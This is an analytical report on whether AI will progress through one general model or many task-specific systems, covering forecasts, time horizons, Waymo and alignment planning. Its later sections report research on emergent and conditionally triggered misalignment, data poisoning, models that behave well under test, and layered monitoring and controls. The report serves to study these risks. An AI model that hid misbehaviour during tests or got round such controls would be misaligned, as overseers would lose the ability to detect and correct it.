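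Robin Hanson told the research group AI Impacts in September 2019 (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*) that most innovation consists of many small improvements and a few larger ones. Part of his evidence was that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and even the largest jumps were a small part of the total improvement. He also said that citations follow much the same pattern in every academic field, with the most-cited papers receiving a fairly small share. He thought that most of the value of tools lies in specific tools, and saw no reason why intelligence should be different. He accepted that AlphaGo was a large advance, but not an unusually large one compared with others in the previous seventy years of computing.

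Earlier that year, in *How lumpy AI services?*, Hanson (2019) had separated his own question of whether innovations arrive in large pieces from Drexler's question of whether one system has to do a large set of tasks. On the second question, he compared AI systems with firms. Firms tend to do for themselves only what needs close coordination and buy the rest, rather than growing into the few giant monopolies that Marx and Engels expected. Hanson thought that Drexler's critics, including Ngo, were too quick to assume that AI would depart from this pattern and become one unified system.

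Language models are evidence against the comparison with firms. Translation, programming and medical questions need little coordination with one another, so on Hanson's account separate suppliers should have handled them. Developers instead trained one model for all of them because this spread the cost of training across the tasks. The firms that use these models may still be specialised, but they buy from a few developers who can afford *F*.

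Hanson's claim about innovation has held up better. A large shared investment can fund several smaller advances rather than one large discovery. Language researchers reached GPT-3 through several smaller steps, and people found uses for language models long before the models could do most jobs. Barnett's example leaves out these early uses, because its general system does nothing until developers have spent the whole $999 billion.

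Barnett recognised that generality comes in degrees. In 2023 he estimated that a model able to automate almost everything would need between 100,000 and 10 billion times the training computation of one barely able to automate a few valuable tasks. If training computation grew fourfold every year, that increase would take roughly eight to seventeen years. This is much faster than the gradual automation over several decades that he was arguing against, but much less sudden than his example.

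### Whether adaptation stays cheap

Barnett's prediction of sudden automation depends heavily on his assumption that adapting the general system costs only $1 billion per task. Suppose we keep his total of $1 trillion for the first task but divide it as Cursor divided its computing, with $150 billion for the general system and $850 billion for each adaptation. With $100 billion a year to spend, developers would automate two tasks in twenty years, the same number as with separate training.

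Cursor is an extreme case. It was trying to match the best models in the world at programming, which is a large collection of tasks, and most firms would settle for much less. An accountant's assistant that needs a page of instructions and a few examples costs almost nothing to adapt. The shares also cover only computing, not Moonshot's spending on research and staff. But Cursor's experience isn't unique. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* starts from the premise that better coding agents depend mainly on better training infrastructure rather than larger models. Laboratories that buy practice tasks by the thousand evidently don't expect pretraining alone to be enough.

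Expensive adaptation does less to weaken the case for sharing. If a model needs costly practice to learn a job, a specialist trained from scratch would probably need the same practice, so its cost cancels out in *c* − *a*. Making Composer 2.5 from Kimi would still have been cheaper than making it from nothing, by up to 15 per cent, the share of the training that Cursor didn't have to do itself. Raising *a* alone makes little difference as long as *a* stays well below *c*. In the earlier invented example, raising the cost of adaptation from $0.1 million to $2.5 million lowers the specialist's break-even point only from 2.1 billion uses to 1.8 billion.

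More training in the early stages may also make later reinforcement learning more productive. Cursor tested this by giving copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then putting each copy through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that were better at predicting code after pretraining earned higher rewards.

Barnett became less confident that adaptation already required few resources. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote that developers were "painstakingly" fine-tuning models on narrow tasks, and that the resulting skills generalised poorly. They compared this with language research before GPT-3, and predicted that training models in thousands of varied environments would let them adapt quickly to new tasks.

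"The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL" also estimates how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person roughly six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Using as much computing for reinforcement learning as leading developers use for pretraining would require about a thousand times more practice, or some 6,000 years of work, and the essay gives 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude. Nobody could write that many tasks by hand at a reasonable cost, so it proposes having models rebuild existing software from detailed specifications, since a program can check whether the copy behaves like the original.

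If this worked, developers would pay for most of the practice once, as part of *F*, and *a* would fall for every later job. Automation could then speed up suddenly, as in Barnett's original example. Even Barnett and colleagues, who sell training environments, don't claim this would cover every job. They doubt that rebuilding software would make a model competent at high-level management, so adapting a model to the job of Ngo's chief executive could remain expensive.

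## What the answer changes in forecasts of AI progress

If adapting a general model stays expensive, jobs with little training data may take far longer to automate than programming has. People who disagree about the two paths should therefore disagree about how long that will take and how much they can infer about those jobs from an impressive result in software.

### Which jobs come first

If developers have to train a separate system for each task, they will automate jobs roughly in the order in which they can collect data and check results. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites the AI researcher Jason Wei's rule that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Bookkeeping should come early, because a program can check whether the accounts balance. Running a company should come very late, since its results take a long time to appear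 and are hard to check. The delay between the two could last decades, because developers can't automate a job until someone finds a way to train a system for it.

A developer on the general-first path would probably automate bookkeeping before management too, because plentiful data still helps after broad training, as laboratories' large purchases of practice tasks show. But the delay between the two should be much shorter than with separate training. A system that could learn a new job from very little data might move from bookkeeping to management within a few years, and take up many other jobs with little data at about the same time. The length of the delay is therefore much stronger evidence about which path is right than the order of automation.

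The answer also affects how we should interpret AI progress in software. If skills transfer well, a model that has improved at long programming projects has probably also improved at planning and at noticing its own mistakes, so we should expect it to be better at managing people's work too. If skills transfer badly, the improvement mainly shows that developers had plenty of programs to train the model on and plenty of tests to score its code.

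Software could still matter indirectly, because AI research is largely programming. Drexler expected automated research to supply new services on demand. However, automated researchers building an AI nurse would still need evidence of what good nursing involves, which better programming doesn't produce by itself.

### Progress in different kinds of work

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task at which an agent has a 50 per cent chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times human experts on each task, then fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon has even odds on tasks that take an expert two hours, although the agent itself usually works several times faster.

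By 2026 the longest measured time horizons exceeded ten hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Nearly all of these tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) roughly estimated time horizons for other kinds of work from published benchmark scores. Leading models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

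The fiftyfold gap is about 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use would be about 23 months behind software. METR also put the delay at about two years. If both horizons kept growing at the same rate, the gap would stay fiftyfold and the delay would stay at about two years.

Self-driving was improving much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla's system, which METR estimated by a different method based on how long the system runs between failures. If software horizons double every four months, the ratio of software to driving horizons grows about fivefold each year, and the delay between the two keeps getting longer. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it warned that the individual estimates were noisy and that it had very few domains with short horizons.

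According to a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

The similar growth rates in software and computer use could come from transfer or from developers training harder on both at once. The same ambiguity arises when benchmark scores rise together. METR's figures are more useful for showing how large the gaps are than for explaining them.

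Agents usually find quick jobs easier, but later work suggests that short computer tasks are an exception. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on long computer tasks and sorted the tasks by how long a skilled person needs. Tasks that people found harder were generally harder for agents too. But of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1 per cent were easy for agents, and 44.4 per cent were hard. Even when the job was short, the agents struggled to see what was on the screen and interact with it. The researchers conclude that trends from software "transfer only partially" to general computer use.

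The jobs that seem simplest to people are not always the first that agents can do. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers in several occupations. The agents came closest to human quality in writing and data analysis, but were mediocre at routine administration and repetitive computation. Agents have improved since then, so the exact ranking may be out of date. The result fits the idea that general models do best where their training data are richest, since the web contains far more essays than recordings of clerks filling in forms.

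METR's tasks are also easier than most work because they are self-contained, they come with clear instructions, and a program can score them. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours, rather than what an employee with years at the firm could do. Developers can turn anything a program can score into a reinforcement learning environment, so benchmarks tend to favour the kinds of work that models have practised.

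Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon further. According to the January note, some jobs are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, and METR can't measure horizons at 99 per cent reliability without far more tasks. Even at 80 per cent reliability, a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had a horizon of only 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

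The largest gap in the evidence is in the jobs Ngo's argument is about. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that its benchmarks barely test the main skills these jobs need. A forecaster who extends the software trend to these jobs is assuming strong transfer.

### Ngo's forecasts from 2020

Ngo's most confident forecast was that task-specific training would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the general approach. By June 2026, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, which works out at about three crashes instead of about 58.

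These are Waymo's own figures, although the underlying crash reports go to the federal safety regulator and Quartz (2026) says the research was peer reviewed. Quartz also cites analysts who warn that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. So the cars appear much safer than people where they operate, but Waymo has not shown that they could drive safely anywhere a person can.

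Waymo's path is harder to classify. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with two main parts. One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with lasers) so that the car can react quickly. The other interprets unusual scenes. Waymo trained the second part "using Gemini", Google's general model, and then fine-tuned it on driving. For example, if a vehicle is on fire but the lane ahead is clear, this part can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo then distils the large model into a smaller one that fits in the car, where a separate layer of software checks each planned movement.

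In this report's terms, then, the Waymo driver is part purpose-built specialist and part adapted specialist.

The company also uses a general model to supply data it lacks. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional worlds, to simulate events its cars had never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Most of its competitors train their simulators from scratch on what their own cars have recorded. Waymo has plenty of data on ordinary driving but almost none on such rare events, so it makes sense that it turned to a broadly trained model to simulate them. Ngo's argument about scarce data would lead us to expect this division within a single job, with broad training used for the parts that have little data.

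(The Gemini assistant that passengers can talk to in some Waymo cars has no bearing on this. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) says that it works entirely independently of the driving system.)

Ngo's forecast about driving still looks mostly right. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, three years before Google released Gemini, and there is no well-known case of a general model driving as safely without extensive training on driving. It is still unclear how much of Waymo's present safety record depends on Gemini. Comparing the system's performance with and without the part trained using Gemini would help show this.

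Ngo was more tentative about medicine, law and mathematics. He thought task-specific training might automate most of the work in these professions if developers could gather the right data. His forecast is hard to call wrong, because he said only that this might happen, and no system of either kind has clearly automated most of the work in any of them. But the general-first path has made more progress than he suggested it would. General models lead most recent medical comparisons, and they overtook DeepMind's dedicated mathematics systems within a year. Harvey, a well-known legal assistant, runs on general models from OpenAI and other companies.

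Driving and mathematics both have plenty of data, yet specialised training led in driving, while general models soon took over in mathematics. Working in words may be a poor way to drive, as it is to play chess or forecast the weather, because a car has to turn sensor readings into steering within a fraction of a second. If so, Ngo was right that data matter, but it also matters how well a task suits working in words.

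Ngo's third forecast was that general systems would be the first to do jobs such as chief executive. No AI system has taken over that job at a major company, so the forecast remains open. If one does, it will almost certainly have started as a general model, because few developers now start any other way, so confirming the forecast wouldn't tell us much. His more interesting claim was that such a system would need little further training for the job. If a company spent billions of dollars preparing a general model for management, that would be evidence against this claim.

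### What counts as one system

Some forecasting questions partly decide between the two paths in their wording. The forecasting site Metaculus has a popular question about the first "weakly general" AI, which originally appeared as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It asks for "a single unified software system" that can do four things:

1. Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
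2. Score at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd questions, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to.
3. Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

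The question also requires that the system "not simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized ..." like these. It should be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for instance, or report on its progress in the game. Four excellent programs that each passed one test would not count. Drexler's services could therefore automate a great deal of work for years without resolving the question.

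But the requirement applies to the finished system, however developers trained it. A single network distilled from a dozen specialists, as in DeepSeek's method, would satisfy it. A dozen adapted models behind separate interfaces might not, even if they all came from the same general model. A strict judge could also reject a broadly trained system under the limit on SAT exams, because a model pretrained on much of the web has probably read more than ten.

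On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027, and the middle half ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The first date had passed, so forecasters gave roughly a one in four chance that someone had already announced a qualifying system. This is possible because the question resolves to the date when the system was first described, even if the judges recognise it later.

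The median forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was 17 October 2027 at the end of October 2025. By June 2026 it had moved to 23 June 2028, as Metaculus showed at the time, before returning to 2027. Over the whole year it moved about six weeks earlier. The median for a harder question about the first "general" AI moved much further, from June 2033 to November 2030. The harder question also requires a single unified system, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies its criteria.

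Surveys of AI researchers have usually defined their milestones so that any collection of systems could meet them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked when machines would be "collectively able to perform almost all tasks" that matter economically better than the median person paid to do each one. A thousand systems, each built for one task, could meet that definition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked when "unaided machines" would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a definition that a collection of systems could also meet.

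Small changes in these definitions can produce very different dates. The 2017 survey gave a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years, but the same chance of every occupation being fully automated only within 122 years. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the dates were 2047 and 2116. The two questions are almost the same, since an occupation consists of tasks.

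The researchers were surprised by the gap of nearly seventy years between the two dates. One possible explanation is that the survey asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before it asked about all occupations. These questions may have led people to imagine automating jobs one at a time, as on the task-by-task path, whereas "every task" may suggest a single very capable machine. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, but a forecaster who quotes only one date leaves out the gap.

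The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding definition in its 2026 survey. It asked about "a commercially available AI system" that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals on at least 90 per cent of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If so, the median expert expected this in 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047.

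That definition leaves open whether a general agent that calls on specialist models would count as one system. It also limits only the cost of running the system, so a developer could spend any amount on training it for each occupation. A system could therefore meet the definition through transfer or through thousands of separate training projects.

The wording of a question can change a forecast even when the forecaster's view of AI progress stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance that AI systems will jointly be able to do some set of tasks by 2030. If they can, the forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that a single system will be able to do all of them by then. The forecast is 50 per cent if the question allows a collection of systems and 35 per cent if it requires a single system.

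### How far a forecast should move

The numbers in the next example are also invented. A forecaster wants to know whether AI will do a particular data-poor job by 2032. She gives a probability of 0.60 if skills transfer strongly between tasks and 0.15 if they don't. If she is 70 per cent confident in strong transfer, her forecast is

0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.465.

If new evidence lowers her confidence to 40 per cent, the forecast becomes

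0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.33.

Each fall of ten percentage points in her belief in strong transfer lowers the forecast by 4.5 points, a tenth of the difference between her forecasts with strong transfer (0.60) and without it (0.15). For a job with plenty of data, she might give 0.90 with strong transfer and 0.80 without it. Lowering her belief in strong transfer from 0.70 to 0.40 would then lower her forecast only from 0.87 to 0.84. People who disagree strongly about transfer can therefore make similar forecasts about programming, so we can't use the accuracy of those forecasts to decide whom to trust about management.

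It takes fairly strong evidence to lower someone's probability of strong transfer from 70 to 40 per cent. The odds would have to fall from 7:3 to 2:3, so the evidence must be 3.5 times as likely if transfer is weak as if it is strong.

Much of the news about AI is weaker evidence than that. Suppose she hears that laboratories are buying more practice tasks, which Patel takes as a sign of poor generalisation. She might think such purchases 90 per cent likely if transfer is weak and 70 per cent likely if it is strong, because practice can be profitable either way. Her belief in strong transfer should then fall only from 70 to about 64 per cent, and her forecast from 0.465 to 0.44.

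The most informative observations would be surprising under only one of the two views. The table shows which way some possible observations should move a forecaster, all else being equal.

| Observation | Belief in strong transfer | Forecast for data-poor jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A model does well at an unfamiliar kind of job for which nobody built practice tasks | Up | Earlier |
| Each new model needs far fewer examples to master an unfamiliar program | Up | Earlier |
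| Computer-use horizons catch up with software without extra practice at computer use | Up | Earlier |
| Computer-use horizons catch up only after developers buy much more practice | Little change | Earlier only for jobs that developers can simulate |
| Software horizons keep growing while those in other domains stall | Down | Later |
| A general model with little training on driving matches Waymo's safety record | Up | Earlier |
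| A purpose-built system beats general and adapted models at a data-poor job | Slightly down | Earlier, because direct training needs less data than expected |
| An agent improves greatly during three months at a firm, compared with a fresh copy given the same written instructions | Little change | Earlier, because learning on the job can make up for weak transfer |
| A general model needs a huge, expensive training programme before it can manage a company | Down | Later for other jobs of this kind |
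| Laboratories spend more on practice tasks | Slightly down | Slightly later |
| Scores on many benchmarks rise together | Little change | Little change |

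## What the answer changes in alignment planning

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives rather than from a lack of skill. For example, an accounting model is misaligned if it reads an invoice correctly and hides it from the auditors, but not if it misreads the invoice through lack of skill.

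If developers train one general model and specialise it afterwards, a safety team can concentrate on that model, but any flaw the team misses may end up in thousands of products. Systems trained separately for each task can each do less harm alone, but somebody has to check all of them and how they interact. A thousand such systems form 499,500 pairs, not counting larger groups. Planners already face some of both problems, because developers adapt most of today's specialised systems from a few general models, and some products combine several specialised systems.

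### Specialisation as a safety measure

Carlsmith discusses specialisation as a way to limit what a system can do. Less capable systems are easier to predict and correct. They also have less chance of gaining power against people's wishes, and so more reason to cooperate. A system that excels at one kind of scientific research but can't hack, invest, manipulate people or plan a war seems much less dangerous than one that can do all of these, and it may be about as useful for curing cancer.

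This safety has drawbacks. A factory that changes its product may have to replace its specialised robots, and someone with separate assistants for email, scheduling and travel has to coordinate them. Carlsmith borrows the example of a smartphone, which most people would rather carry than a separate torch and camera, even though the best separate ones are better. The drawbacks are smallest in jobs with plenty of data and largest in jobs such as chief executive, which perhaps only a general system can learn.

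Specialisation reduces the number of ways a system can cause harm, but the worst of them may remain. A system that is good only at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely, and one that is good only at biology could design a virus.

The safety case for specialisation is also much stronger for purpose-built specialists than for those adapted from general models. Carlsmith notes that training on large amounts of internet text seems a poor way to limit what a system understands about its own situation. AlphaGo models only the Go board, so it can't plan to stop people switching it off. If developers adapt a language model for accounting, its original training text probably covered hacking, audits and how companies shut AI systems down, and fine-tuning on ledgers isn't designed to remove that knowledge.

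A firm can also use external controls to limit what an adapted model can do. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor without giving him access to the company's bank account. A firm could let its accounting model draft payments but require a person to send them. Such controls have to improve as models do, since a model that is good enough at hacking may get around them.

### Narrow parts and a broad whole

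Carlsmith imagines a chief executive made of four systems: one predicts earnings, one writes plans, one judges whether the plans are legal and ethical, and one divides up the work. The combination is designed to raise the company's earnings within the law, although none of the four has that goal on its own. Carlsmith adds that systems interacting in unforeseen ways might also come to act like an agent without anyone intending it.

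Testing each part separately can miss failures of the whole system. Suppose the system that judges legality wrongly passes only one illegal plan in a thousand. If the planning system produces 10,000 illegal plans, about ten get through. If breaking the law is profitable, those ten may well have the highest predicted earnings, in which case the company adopts one of them even though no part of the system was aiming for an illegal plan.

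People could take over some of the parts, such as judging legality, but this is a useful check only if their judgement really constrains the other parts. A reviewer who checks 500 plans an hour has about seven seconds for each. Carlsmith thinks companies will probably come under pressure to automate more completely because human reviewers slow their systems down.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind apply a similar idea to networks of agents, citing Drexler's services as a precedent. In what they call "patchwork AGI", general capability first appears in a group of agents, none of which is general by itself. In their example, one agent delegates work on a financial report to three others. One searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and the third runs code to find trends. The original agent then writes the summary.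 A single current agent with a search engine and a code interpreter could probably do all of this, so the example illustrates how the work might be divided but is weaker evidence that it needs to be.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a patchwork of agents may be harder to test for safety than a single general system. A developer can test a single system before releasing it and add safeguards if the results are worrying, but a patchwork may have no clear moment of arrival and no owner able to test it. It might grow gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a program that is better at sharing out work among existing agents. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

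Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the markets in which agents trade services, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market rules might tie every agent to a verified legal owner and require a deposit, which the agent would lose if it behaved maliciously. Circuit breakers would slow or halt activity that grew suspiciously fast. They think such a market might be easier to govern than one powerful system, because regulators would deal with visible transactions rather than an opaque thought process. However, they accept that agents have to affect the outside world to be very useful, and that harm can spread through any connection to it.

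Layered protection works best if the layers fail for different reasons, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If four checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions and their misses are unrelated, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all four. If all four rely on models with the same blind spot, as many as one in ten could get through.

### Faults from a shared base model

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) compares a fault in a popular base model to a manufacturing fault in a part used in many cars. It argues that developers of such models have a greater duty of care than other developers. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) adds that attackers could introduce faults by tampering with the training data, and that businesses built on one model could all collapse if its provider withdrew access.

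A shared fault can also harm the same people repeatedly. Suppose three banks use models that each wrongly reject 10 per cent of loan applicants. All three banks will wrongly reject one applicant in 1,000 if the models' mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten if the mistakes are identical. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data appears to make such repeated failures more common. Its results for shared base models were mixed and depended on how developers adapted the models, so an inherited fault doesn't always have the same effect.

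The two paths can produce the same average number of faulty agents but very different worst cases. Suppose any newly trained system has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault. Of 1,000 separately trained specialists, about ten will have one. If developers instead adapt 1,000 specialists from a single base model that passes on its faults, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will inherit a serious fault and a 1 per cent chance that all of them will. The average is ten in both cases, but a thousand simultaneous failures could be much harder to recover from than ten scattered ones.

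On the other hand, sharing the cost of training leaves few developers of base models, so inspectors can spend far longer on each model than they could on each of 1,000 separate systems. If this scrutiny cut the chance of a serious fault in the base model to 0.1 per cent, the average number of faulty specialists would fall from ten to one. Repairs spread less easily than faults, though, because a firm that has fine-tuned its own copy has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model, and a developer that has released a model openly can't recall the copies.

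This calculation also assumes that adaptation adds no faults of its own.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model for a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

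*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including law, personal finance and car maintenance. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each field, with correct and incorrect answers, and tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts. Models trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. Asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, which is worrying because reviewers are less likely to notice them. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers.

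Wang and colleagues traced much of the effect to features inside the model that represent kinds of character. Strengthening a "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features with similar effects in four open models, where strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. On this account, models acquire such features during pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad examples amplifies them. If so, all the specialists adapted from one base model inherit the same potential for bad behaviour, even if the base model behaves well. A purpose-built model trained only on ledgers would have had little opportunity to learn these features.

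Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data. The further a prompt was from that data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated this figure from averages over groups of prompts, at the layer where the correlation was strongest, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

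Li and colleagues also looked for a single direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to misalignment. Models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had similar directions, but the direction in the model trained on insecure code was unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. A safety team therefore can't assume that a detector or repair developed for one specialised model will work for another, even if both come from the same base model.

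### How often ordinary specialisation does harm

Most firms don't fine-tune models on deliberately bad advice. Wang and colleagues found that natural human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Vetter and colleagues found that web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause broad misalignment, although artificial questions and answers based on those documents did. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions and found that even the most highly rated answers caused some misalignment, while the lowest-rated answers caused more.

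Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's existing safety training. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) reviews evidence from several model families, including some models adapted to biomedicine, finance and law. One explanation is that safety training often affects mainly the first few words of an answer, so further training easily disturbs it. The results vary widely. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. One medical model, UltraMedical, became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe.

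The broadest comparison of emergent misalignment so far also found large differences between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and excluded questions from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

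Δ = (*r*_after − *r*_before) / (1 − *r*_before),

where *r* is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If a model deceives users in 50 per cent of answers before fine-tuning and 75 per cent afterwards, Δ is 0.5, because the model has moved halfway from where it started to the worst possible score.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to model size. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed. But Ministral also became less capable, which may account for part of its score. Qwen's near-zero result may reflect the fine-tuning method, which left an important part of its unusual network untouched. Each combination was trained only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

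Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of misalignment need stronger evidence before they can guide decisions about releasing or regulating models. According to Domingues and colleagues, Gupta's team found that reported rates of misalignment shift substantially when a different AI judge marks the same answers, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a commercial specialist would misbehave. But the experiments show that a narrow change in training can have broad effects, which is enough reason to test for them.

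### Testing after specialisation

Testing only the base model may miss problems that fine-tuning introduces, and testing the specialist with standard questions may miss them too. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. The rate rose to 22.3 per cent when it was told to put its answers into a Python template resembling the insecure training examples. For GPT-4.1, the rate with the template was 31.2 per cent.

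The trigger can also be a topic. Another version of GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

These results weaken an earlier reason for optimism. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 harmless examples, and their models passed the standard tests. But the models could still be misaligned when a prompt contained cues related to code, so the extra training hid some of the misalignment rather than removing it.

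A firm testing an AI accountant should therefore ask about subjects outside accounting, but in the format of accounting work, for example by putting a question about making money quickly into the description field of an invoice. It should ask the base model the same questions to see what fine-tuning changed. It should also score different kinds of behaviour separately. In Domingues and colleagues' study, the models' average score on the eight standard questions was 0.00 after fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset, although the same training had increased discrimination by 0.18 on the study's scale.

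Developers who combine several specialists into one model should be especially careful to test each specialist before using it as a teacher. If one of twelve teachers is faulty, it might supply about 8 per cent of the training data, and Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment when only 5 per cent of the data was insecure code. That result may not carry over to DeepSeek's method of combining specialists, which differs from ordinary fine-tuning.

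No test can cover every possible cue. Carlsmith also points out that a capable system with bad objectives might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A clean result should make a firm more confident in its AI accountant, but it doesn't justify giving the model unsupervised control of the bank account.

### Proposals to build only narrow tools

Some people would rather not build general agents at all. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, proposed that nobody should build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would enforce this partly by limiting computing power. Tools with only one or two of these properties, such as AlphaFold, would still be allowed.

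Some useful tools may be hard to make without broad training. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) accepts that small specialised models could be valuable for safety, but finds two obstacles to making them. In experiments on an artificial task, networks sometimes had to train on a wide range of data to learn a narrow skill, because the skill depended on simpler ones that the narrow data didn't teach. A developer could instead cut a specialist out of a general model, but the parts of a network that support one skill often support others too. The researchers investigated a training method that gathers the wanted skills into separable parts and removes the rest. If such methods work on large models, a developer could train a general model first and still produce a narrow specialist from it.

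The main objection to building only narrow tools is competition. A company that sells several tools and leaves the customer to coordinate them may lose to one that sells an agent to do the whole job. Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who says people want to be at their destination without driving, rather than get good directions from a map. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to keep making the leading systems more capable, so a safety strategy that works only for limited systems could become obsolete. He also warns that the limited systems may not be capable enough to invent better safety methods before then, as the strategy's supporters might hope.

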